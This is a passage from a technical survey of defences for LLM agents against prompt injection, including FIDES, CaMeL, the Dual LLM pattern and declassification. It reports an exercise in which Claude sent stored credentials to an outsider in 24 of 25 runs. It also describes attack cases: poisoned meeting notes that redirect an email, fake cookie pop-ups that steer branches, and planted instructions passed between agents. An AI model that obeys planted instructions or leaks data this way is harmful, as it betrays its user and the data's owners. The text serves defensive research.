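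3. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on any data the tool read.

The check does not involve the model. A hostile email may cause the model to request a harmful call, but cannot change the label on that call.

FIDES has two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a tool call only if the model's context contained nothing untrusted when it generated the call. The permitted-flow policy allows a call to send data only if every recipient may read that data.

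Permitted flow alone does not stop a stranger from steering the agent, but it limits what he can gain, because data still goes only to people entitled to it. Trusted action alone can let data go to people not on the data's list of readers. Costa and colleagues accept this because a decision made in a trusted context is presumably what the user wanted. In their tests, an outgoing email has to satisfy either policy, a money transfer trusted action, and adding guests to a calendar event both.

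If every tool result went straight into the context, the first email the agent read would make all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES therefore hides any result that would raise the context's label. It stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can use that name as an argument in another call, and FIDES fills in the contents after the model has written the call. The call keeps the label of the context, and the hidden argument keeps its own.

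### Two email tasks

Nora's three latest emails are from her accountant, from Tom and from the stranger. A text that combines them is untrusted, and only Nora may read it, because she is the only person who may read all three emails. Suppose she asks the assistant to send the emails to her deputy, Ben, and on another day asks it to check them for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. Both tasks follow examples in the FIDES paper.

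| Step | Send the emails to Ben | Arrange any meeting they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nora makes her request | Context is trusted and public | Context is trusted and public |
| The agent fetches the emails | FIDES hides them in a variable, and the context's label stays the same | FIDES hides them in a variable, and the context's label stays the same |
| The model chooses its next action | It does not need to see the emails | It opens the variable, and the context becomes untrusted and for Nora only |
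| The model requests the final call | A message to Ben containing the variable | A calendar event on Friday with two guests, Alice and Charlie |
| FIDES checks the call | Allowed, because the decision is trusted | Blocked, because the decision is untrusted and the guests are not permitted readers |

Ben isn't a permitted reader of the emails either. FIDES still lets the agent send them to him because the decision to send them came from Nora's request, and no email could have influenced it.

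The calendar task fails even if none of the emails are malicious. FIDES cannot distinguish a real invitation from a planted instruction, so it blocks any consequential decision the model makes after reading either one. To get around this, Costa and colleagues propose having a second model, with no tools, read the emails and return only yes or no, an answer short enough for the policy to accept.

### Label creep

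Once the model has opened the variable, the stranger's email stays in its context for the rest of the session. If Nora then asks the assistant to pay a supplier, FIDES blocks the payment, even if she dictates the amount and account number herself. Joining labels can only add restrictions, so an untrusted context never becomes trusted again and the set of permitted readers can only shrink. This buildup of restrictions is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gradually makes a system less able to do useful work.

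Taint can persist in stored data and affect later sessions. Flowsh, Kim and colleagues' command line, gives each file one label and keeps it after the command ends. If a command adds a line of untrusted text to a file, every later command that reads any part of the file inherits the label.

Gregory and colleagues examined whether dividing the work among several agents would contain label creep. They simulated thousands of tasks without a language model and counted the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Agents that could contact each other directly had the lowest share, because an agent that relays data picks up the data's label. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central agent raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct contact. Using more agents lowered the share, although the number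 of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Assigning the sensitive calls to a few agents also lowered it. No arrangement eliminated the creep, and Gregory and colleagues concluded that agents also need a way to lower labels.

### What explicit secrecy leaves out

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers the data that a run moves but not the choices that determined what the run did.

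To define it, take one run and list its tool calls in order, with their arguments. This fixed list acts as a function g on the stored data d, meaning everything the tools can read or write. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d) ≈ g(d′) whenever d ≈ d′,

where ≈ means that the public parts are the same. Repeating the same calls with different secrets must therefore leave the same public data.

Suppose the assistant calls a tool that forwards email number 3, the accountant's note, to Tom. If the note had said something else, the same call would have put different text in Tom's inbox, so the run violates explicit secrecy.

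Assistant C, which chose between two fixed replies according to the firm's cash, satisfies explicit secrecy. When cash is short, its list contains one call, which sends "It arrives on Tuesday." Repeating that call with enough cash would send the same words. But the assistant violates noninterference, because it would have made a different call if there had been enough cash.

Explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer can infer from which tools the agent called and in what order. If the agent looks up emergency loans on a public website only when cash is short, the site's owner can infer the shortage from the visit. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and the size of network packets, and they assume in their formal argument that the model always gives the same response to the same context.

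FIDES is stricter than explicit secrecy in one respect. If the model read a note and retyped it in an email, explicit secrecy would permit the email, because the wording of each call belongs to the fixed list. FIDES can still block the email, because it gives the retyped text the label of everything in the context.

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive. Enforcing it would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool that might write public data once it had called any tool that might read a secret. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, also settle for less than noninterference.

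A system that sees the whole plan in advance can also track secrets that leak through choices. In *SPA* (2026), a verifier checks each step of the agent's plan before the plan runs. If the plan branches on a secret, the verifier adds the secret's label to every step inside the branch, as a type checker raises its pc label. It would therefore reject a plan that sends Tom one of two replies depending on how much cash the firm has.

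### The AgentDojo results

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also has 36 injection tasks, each with a goal for the attacker. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task from the same setting, and assumed that the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

An ordinary agent based on GPT-4o achieved the attacker's goal in 152 cases. With FIDES's variables but no policy checks, the number fell to 21, about the same as the 20 for a defence in which the model chooses in advance which tools the task needs. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent, so the variables matter mainly because they let the agent get more work done under those checks.

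The labels in this test were unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. A company labelling its own data has no list of future attacks. Costa and colleagues also reached zero successful attacks only after inspecting the runs and discounting three successes that AgentDojo's scorer had counted against FIDES with checks. They explain that the scorer sometimes counted calls that the policy had blocked, or actions that the policy deliberately allows.

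The table compares the ordinary agent without checks to FIDES with checks when neither was under attack. It also gives the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on data the agent must read first.

| Setting | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, ordinary | o1, FIDES | Actions depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% | 10.0% |
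| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% | 42.9% |

FIDES lost the most in banking and Slack, where over 40% of the tasks are of this kind. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action policy is designed to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and sometimes made calls it did not need. The stronger o1 used the variables better.

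Costa and colleagues emphasise a comparison more favourable to FIDES, in which both agents face the same checks. FIDES then completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. Because the ordinary GPT-4o agent had no variables to protect its context from label creep, it completed only 37.5% of the banking tasks and 20.0% of the Slack tasks under the checks.

The labels also don't show whether a decision is sensible. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because of its high amount, without reading the untrusted description, and changed the password. FIDES correctly allowed the change, since no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

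### Results with newer models

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues tested FIDES on models newer than GPT-4o (May 2024) and o1 (December 2024), including GPT-5 (August 2025), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up from largely the same team. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to label checks. Commercial agents often ask the user to approve consequential actions, and counting completed tasks does not show the advantage of an agent that needs fewer approvals.

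Their results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo were as follows. The last column counts the approvals needed across all the tasks that the agent completed.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

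Prudentia is a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies. The model must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to vouch for an email once, instead of asking them to approve every action that follows from it.

These figures measure how burdensome the checks are, not how well they stop attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop any harmful call that failed a check, although they acknowledge that people who face frequent requests start approving them without much thought. They did test attacks using another benchmark, WASP, which plants instructions in simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. These attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted Prudentia. But the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without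 reading anything untrusted.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a much larger drop in task completion when it applied FIDES's policy through its own enforcement system. The agent completed 33.2% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from and 83.7% when its only defence was a repeated reminder of the user's request. The gap between 33.2% and Kolluri and colleagues' 57.1% suggests that the size of the drop depends heavily on the system around the policy.

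AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become a weak test of label checks. Zhou and colleagues found that every standard attack they tried failed against both CaMeL and their own system, even without label policies. The reason to use the checks is now to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, since a check gives the same result however persuasive the planted text is.

### Replies that no policy checks

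FIDES checks labels only before tool calls. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so the agent can show its user text with any label. This is reasonable for confidentiality, since Nora is allowed to read her own mail, but it means that no integrity check covers the output she is most likely to act on.

One of AgentDojo's travel attacks only tries to make the agent recommend a particular place. It doesn't change which tools the agent calls or send anyone private data. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not protect against such attacks, and they don't count them as successful injections. The stranger who writes to Nora could slant her inbox summary the same way without violating any policy.

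An agent's reply can itself put the user at risk. In one workspace task, the user asks for the link to reset a password, and the mailbox contains messages about the reset from two addresses. Costa and colleagues report that the planner failed to return the correct link because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. No check would stop the agent from showing the user a malicious link, because doing so involves no tool call.

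FIDES keeps the untrusted label on such text. Costa and colleagues suggest that an application could mark the text on screen or withhold it, but withholding it could make the agent much less useful. *SPA* treats the display as another destination with its own policy, and checks each item before showing it. A policy that refuses untrusted text would keep it from reaching Nora, but she would then get no summary of the stranger's email.

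### Guaranteed and estimated labels

Label creep comes from assuming that a model's output may depend on everything in its context. The assumption is safe because, as Columbia University's DAPLab points out in *Information Flow Control* (2026), any part of the input can influence any later part of the output. But it is often too cautious, as when Nora's assistant could not send Tom the delivery date.

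*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem, and argues that for now an output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. FIDES and Flowsh follow this rule, which preserves their guarantees if the original labels are right, because nobody has to judge which passages influenced an output.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping only the labels of the inputs that influenced the response. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, it identifies a subset of messages that appears to be enough, generates the response again from that subset, and gives the new response a label based on the subset. In the paper's journal version (2025), this label was more permissive in over 85% of cases than the label from a baseline in which a model tried to predict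 the right label by introspection.

If the model generates the response again from only the selected messages, the new response cannot copy from the discarded ones. But the system had all the messages when it selected the subset, so a secret or an attacker's text may have affected the selection. The narrower label is therefore sound for explicit flows but not for implicit ones. If a system kept the original response and removed the labels that seemed unimportant, the remaining label would be only an estimate.

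*GIF* measures how much a passage influences the model's output, rather than whether it does. It makes small changes to the model's internal representation of the passage and measures how much the probabilities of the possible outputs change. A policy can then ignore passages whose influence is small. *GIF* claims only local soundness, which covers small changes around the text the model actually read, whereas noninterference would have to cover every note the accountant could have written.

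*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which audits the logs of finished runs rather than attempting prevention. For each sensitive action, it looks for traces of untrusted text by comparing first the wording and then the meaning, so it can recognise paraphrases. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have acted had the untrusted text been replaced by something neutral. Noninterference also depends on a hypothetical run, but NeuroTaint relies on a model's guess about how that run would have gone. NeuroTaint also stores labels with the agent's memory, so it can connect an action to a document the agent read days earlier.

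Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios covering 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text was meant to reach or influence a sensitive action in half of them. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. When they used FIDES as a detector, it detected 108 of the 200 and raised 106 false alarms.

We can learn little from this comparison about how well FIDES blocks attacks. A system that labels every possible influence is expected to raise false alarms. The 92 misses are more puzzling, since FIDES gives each call the label of its whole context. Forty of them come from four frameworks on which the FIDES detector raised no alarms, which suggests that the labels never reached it. In scenarios that continued into a second session, the labels disappeared when the first session ended. A barrier with missing labels would fail in the same places, and better judgement about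 influence would not fix it.

NeuroTaint only estimates influence, and its results depend on thresholds for how similar two texts must be. It raises alarms after the agent has acted, but it can still help people investigate an incident. There is little independent evidence on such tools. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for tracing what agents do and finds no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the complete chain of records.

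*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026), a study of privacy leaks, combines a fixed check with a model's judgement. The adversary in the study corresponds with the agent and makes requests for private records look like ordinary shared work, without planting hidden instructions. The study's three new attacks obtained between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items against a defence that relied on detailed instructions to the model.

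FlowSeal, the paper's own system, intercepts every call that writes or shares data. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is not approved, a separate model compares the records with the proposed message and labels the message either safe or blocked. This model does not see the conversation, so the adversary can't write to it directly. Across eight attacks, the agent leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items with FlowSeal in place. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences.

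Shim and colleagues prove that their system intercepts every message derived from a protected record and addressed to an unapproved recipient, so such a message gets through only if the separate model wrongly calls it safe. When they replaced the model with a rule that refused every message to an unapproved recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, partly because the owners of the data ignored its requests for permission. When the rule instead approved every message, leakage under one attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. Measured leakage was still 1.3% under the rule that refused everything, so either some data avoided the check or the model that scored the leaks made mistakes.

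Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, but they expect their attacks to work against it because, in their account, its language model enforces the policies. Costa and colleagues instead describe checks that run in code outside the model. Whether the attacks worked would depend on how FIDES labelled the adversary's messages. If the messages arrived as untrusted email, and the records listed their permitted readers, FIDES would refuse to send him the records. If the application passed his messages to the agent as though the user had written them, FIDES would trust his requests and could send him everything he asked for.

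## Keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans

FIDES lets its planning model open a stranger's email and then restricts what the agent may do next. A stricter design settles what the agent will do before the planner can read anything a stranger wrote. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed doing this with two models.

### Two models and a controller

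The privileged model receives the user's request and holds the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller, an ordinary program, sits between them and hides untrusted text behind variable names, as FIDES later did.

Suppose Nora asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and displays it on the privileged model's instruction. The privileged model directs the task without receiving the text of the email or the summary. If the email contains an order to delete Nora's files, only the quarantined model receives that order, and it can't delete anything.

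Willison made one exception, which lets the quarantined model pass on a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is on the list. He also admitted that the design treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting a stranger's text into the request. He called his solution "pretty bad", largely because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

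### An address found in the notes

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed out a further gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. Anyone who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

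CaMeL, the system in that paper, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. First, the privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
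document = fetch(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. The program can require the quarantined model's answer to have a certain form, such as an email address. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values is also tagged with their sources, so `address` is tagged as coming from the notes. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They describe data, whereas a capability in TACIT gives code permission to act.

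Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for `send_email` might require every recipient to have permission to read the attachment. If the notes are accurate and Bob has permission to read the document, the email is sent. If someone has replaced Bob's address, the program stays the same, but the policy denies the call or the system asks the user to approve it.

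This policy doesn't catch every change to the notes. An attacker could leave the address alone and replace the document's name in the notes with that of another file Bob is allowed to read. The email would pass the check, and Bob would get the wrong file.

Like TACIT's wrapper, the separation can keep private data from the company that runs the main model. The privileged model never receives the results of tool calls, so the user could process them with a smaller quarantined model on her own computer.

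Because the whole program exists before any of it runs, software can also check it in advance. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, translates the program into a diagram of its possible steps and tests every path against rules about their order. One rule might forbid cutting a computer off from the network before the incident team approves. Before the program runs, CaMeLoT finds any path that lacks this approval and returns it to the planner for repair, whereas CaMeL would detect the problem only when the program reached that step, possibly after hours of work. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

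### How much work CaMeL gets done

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. It used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The benchmark did record two successful attacks, which Garby and colleagues explain. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the scorer wrongly counted the quotation as an attack.

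Other researchers found much larger losses when they ran CaMeL themselves. With one of the models Hempel and colleagues used, CaMeL completed 40.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 87.0% for the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policies cut the share of banking tasks it completed by about half, to 37.5%.

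These researchers were all presenting rival systems and used different models, so their figures don't replace the original 77%. The banking result is the most informative because only the policies changed. Much of CaMeL's drop in performance seems to come from refusing calls, in addition to the difficulty of planning without seeing the data.

The security results agree more closely. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of Hempel and colleagues' cases and in none of *SecureClaw*'s 629 cases, but these were standard attacks, not designed against CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues warn that twelve earlier defences also did well on standard attacks, until researchers tailored attacks to each one and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Code that checks every call may be harder to defeat than those defences, which relied on a model's judgement. There is still little direct evidence, but in Narisetty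 and colleagues' small test of Progent, a comparable system, 4.2% of standard attacks succeeded, compared with 2.6% of attacks tailored to it.

### Side channels that CaMeL's designers found

Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated side channels in their own system, which Narisetty and colleagues identify as the old problem of implicit flows. For example, a private number may determine how many times a loop contacts an outside server, and whoever runs the server can count the requests.

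CaMeL tracks some implicit flows. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is above some amount, the interpreter tracks the decision's dependence on the balance and blocks the email. Garby and colleagues found a gap when the condition controls an assignment to a variable instead. The interpreter updates the variable's tags only if the assignment runs, so it doesn't track the information revealed by a skipped assignment. CaMeL has no soundness proof to rule out such gaps, and the CaMeL paper calls formalising the system a "crucial direction" for further work.

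Such a proof would need a more realistic standard than noninterference, which an agent violates by sending Bob a private document even when nobody attacks it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows a plan fixed before it reads any untrusted content. The agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing about the user's data that the reference agent wouldn't also have revealed. This standard allows disclosures that are part of the plan, such as sending Bob the document.

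### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and ensuring that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to do this.

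| Pattern | How the agent works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | It picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | It fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data. | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer, and the agent combines the answers. | How the agent treats that one document |
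| Dual LLM | It follows Willison's two-model design. | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | It writes a program first, as CaMeL does. | The values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | It removes the user's prompt before writing the answer. | The request it made from the prompt, such as a database query |

The map-reduce pattern suits tasks like collecting a month's invoices. A separate model instance reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but could do the same with a fake invoice, and that file cannot affect the results for other files.

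The ten case studies in the paper show how each restriction makes an agent less useful. An agent that answers questions from a database, for example, can no longer look at the results and decide whether it needs another query. A short list of permitted tools isn't always safe. An agent that can only find and move files could still find a sensitive file and move it to a public folder.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

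Suppose Nora tells her assistant to do whatever is on her to-do list. The planner cannot write the program without reading the list, because the list determines which tools the task needs. But if the planner reads the list, anyone who can add an item to it can steer the agent.

Planners sometimes get around this, with the same result. AgentDojo includes a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, its planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The planner had still never seen the file, but the file's contents now determined the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues' own agent can complete such tasks by explicitly declaring the file's contents trusted. Attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, and in both the attacker had replaced the payment instructions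 in a file the user had told the agent to obey.

Researchers disagree about how common these tasks are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that an email and calendar assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data. *Trident* (2026) counts 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as dependent on data, and the percentages Costa and colleagues report for FIDES add up to the same number. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6. Part of the gap probably comes from how each paper defines dependence. Li and colleagues treat paying a bill as fully plannable because the agent can plan in advance to read a file and then send money, even though the file supplies the amount and the account.

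Li and colleagues think that real work depends on data much more often, and they built a benchmark of 60 tasks, all of which require the agent to change its plan. For example, an agent may reach a shop's checkout page and find that it must first log in with a code sent by email. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison, while three of the undefended models completed 52% to 60%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but this isn't useful evidence of security because the agent never finished a task.

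Systems that allow some replanning complete more tasks but also let more attacks through. DRIFT starts from a plan but lets a model approve changes to it. With the same three models, it completed 30% to 37% of the tasks, and 0.8% to 3.1% of attacks succeeded. *CapLite* (2026) found the same pattern with small models, where CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. Three systems that rely on a model to write its own restrictions completed more tasks under attack but let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks.

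Li and colleagues designed their tasks to defeat fixed plans, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't show how often it would fail in an ordinary office. The result also depends on the planner, because it can write a program with branches for situations it foresees but hasn't seen.

### Planning for a screen nobody has looked at

Agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking seem the least suited to a fixed plan, since they normally check the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a planner can predict enough to work without seeing the screen. The planner writes a program with branches for the situations it expects, such as a cookie pop-up. While the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen. Another quarantined call answers a yes-or-no question about that description, and the answer selects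 a branch.

These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran, but having them available was important. With one small model looking at the screen, a version without this method solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts, and the full version solved 35.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. For that figure, a task counts as solved if any of the agent's five attempts works. Of 109 tasks in the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 (28.4%) on the first. The first-attempt result is closer to what a user would experience, because benefiting from five attempts requires a way to pick out the successful plan.

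The branches also create a new weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can't add an action to the program but can influence which branch it takes. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie pop-up. The program has a legitimate step for closing such pop-ups, but the quarantined model gives it the position of the advertisement, and the click opens the attacker's website. Policies are little help, because the same click might close a window on one page and delete data on another. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but attacks got past both defences.

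*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a related difficulty with facts that only the untrusted site can supply. If an agent needs to identify the right software project on GitHub, it may have to rely on GitHub's own information. It could not complete the task if it refused to trust the site.

### Instructions that pass between agents

A fixed plan can also fail when agents give one another work, even if each agent uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which treated everything in those instructions as its user's words.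 The third agent therefore included the email to the outsider in its own plan.

Their remedy gives each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and in none with the separate inputs. CaMeL's policies were off in all these runs.

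These defences reduce task completion less when the model that plans is stronger. On a set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate inputs lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without any of these defences, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks designed against it might succeed.

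### What a fixed plan protects

The separation protects the choice of actions. A stranger's text cannot make the agent call a tool that the program doesn't contain. If the program has branches, the text may influence which one runs, but the user's request and the planner have already determined the available branches.

The values inside those actions need other protection. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Hostile text in the calendar cannot change the recipient or add a second email, but it can rewrite the message. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in the two-model design, where an attacker can make the quarantined model return any value. CaMeL's policies can stop some of these values by checking where they came from and who may read the result,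 but they cannot check whether a sentence is true.

A summary written for the user gets the least protection, as under FIDES. The planner never reads the stranger's enquiry, but the model that writes Nora's summary does, and the program displays whatever that model writes. CaMeL is not designed to prevent the enquiry from making the summary misleading. Summarising each email in a separate call, as in the map-reduce pattern, would at least keep the stranger's text from altering what Nora reads about her other emails.

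## Declassification, or deciding what may be released

Sometimes Nora wants private data to reach an outsider. Suppose her bank will extend the firm's overdraft only if she tells it when the firm's cash will run out. The bank isn't allowed to read the accountant's note, so a system that always enforced the note's label would block an email giving the bank that date. The email can go out only if some part of the system has the authority to override the label.

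Declassification deliberately overrides a secrecy label, releasing data to readers the label would exclude. Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, and deliberately treats untrusted data as trusted. Neither changes the data. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, a `declassify` operation returns the same value with a different label.

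A correct answer that depends on a secret violates noninterference, so any system that gives outsiders such answers needs at least one release point. Designers can leave the release point implicit, for example by not labelling the note or by relying on the model to withhold secrets, but the data still leaves through it. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a program that sells information and must keep it secret until the customer pays, then reveal it.

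An override can also correct a label that is too strict, such as the one that keeps Tom from getting his delivery date. Shim and colleagues instruct the separate model in FlowSeal to classify a message as safe only if it does not derive from any protected record. Nora's email to the bank would fail that test, since its purpose is to pass on the note's contents.

Agents also rely on endorsement, often without anyone noticing. Most harnesses trust whatever the user enters, even if someone else wrote it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send stored credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeat runs, because the request appeared to come from its user.

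The programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents limits what an explicit endorsement can do. Endorsing a secret password makes it trusted but leaves it secret. Endorsement also has no effect if untrusted text led the program to perform it, because the result inherits the untrusted label of the decision to endorse. The stranger therefore can't get his email endorsed by asking.

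### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

A policy on *what* may be released might allow Nora's assistant to tell the bank the month when the cash runs out, but nothing else in the note. Sabelfeld and Sands make such policies exact by grouping the possible secrets into classes. In this example, two versions of the note belong to the same class if they name the same month. The assistant releases no more than the month if any two notes in the same class lead to the same public output. If a single class contained every possible note, this condition would be ordinary noninterference.

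A policy on *who* might let Nora, but not Tom, approve the email to the bank. In one well-known scheme, each label names the data's owner, and only the owner can release the data. A policy on *where* might let the model propose a message but allow only one function in the harness to send private data outside. A policy on *when* might let the assistant send a customer his software key only after his payment arrives. Sabelfeld and Sands also count policies that make a leak slow or improbable as *when* policies.

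A declassification policy can fail if it covers one dimension and neglects another. In their example, a shop may reveal up to four digits of a card number per purchase for its records. The policy limits what the shop releases but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who can pick them could collect a 16-digit number in four purchases by choosing different digits each time.

### How a permitted average can reveal one salary

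The firm that publishes its average salary could use this release point:

```
average := declassify((s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 + s5) / 5)
```

With the same five salaries as before, starting with 40,000 and 45,000 dollars, the program publishes 50,000. Now suppose that an earlier line copies the first salary over the others:

```
s2 := s1; s3 := s1; s4 := s1; s5 := s1
average := declassify((s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 + s5) / 5)
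```

The release line is the same, but the program now publishes 40,000, the first employee's exact salary. *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice*, a set of lecture slides, calls this a laundering attack because it uses a permitted release to extract more than the policy was meant to allow. Someone who inspected only the release line would find nothing wrong. An agent could cause the same kind of leak without any attacker, by releasing the average salary for a department with one employee.

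Sabelfeld and Myers proposed a stricter property in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. A program may reveal only what the released expression would have revealed before the program changed any data. If two payrolls start with the same average, the public output must therefore be the same for both. The original program passes, but the altered program fails because swapping the first two salaries leaves the average at 50,000 while changing the published figure from 40,000 to 45,000.

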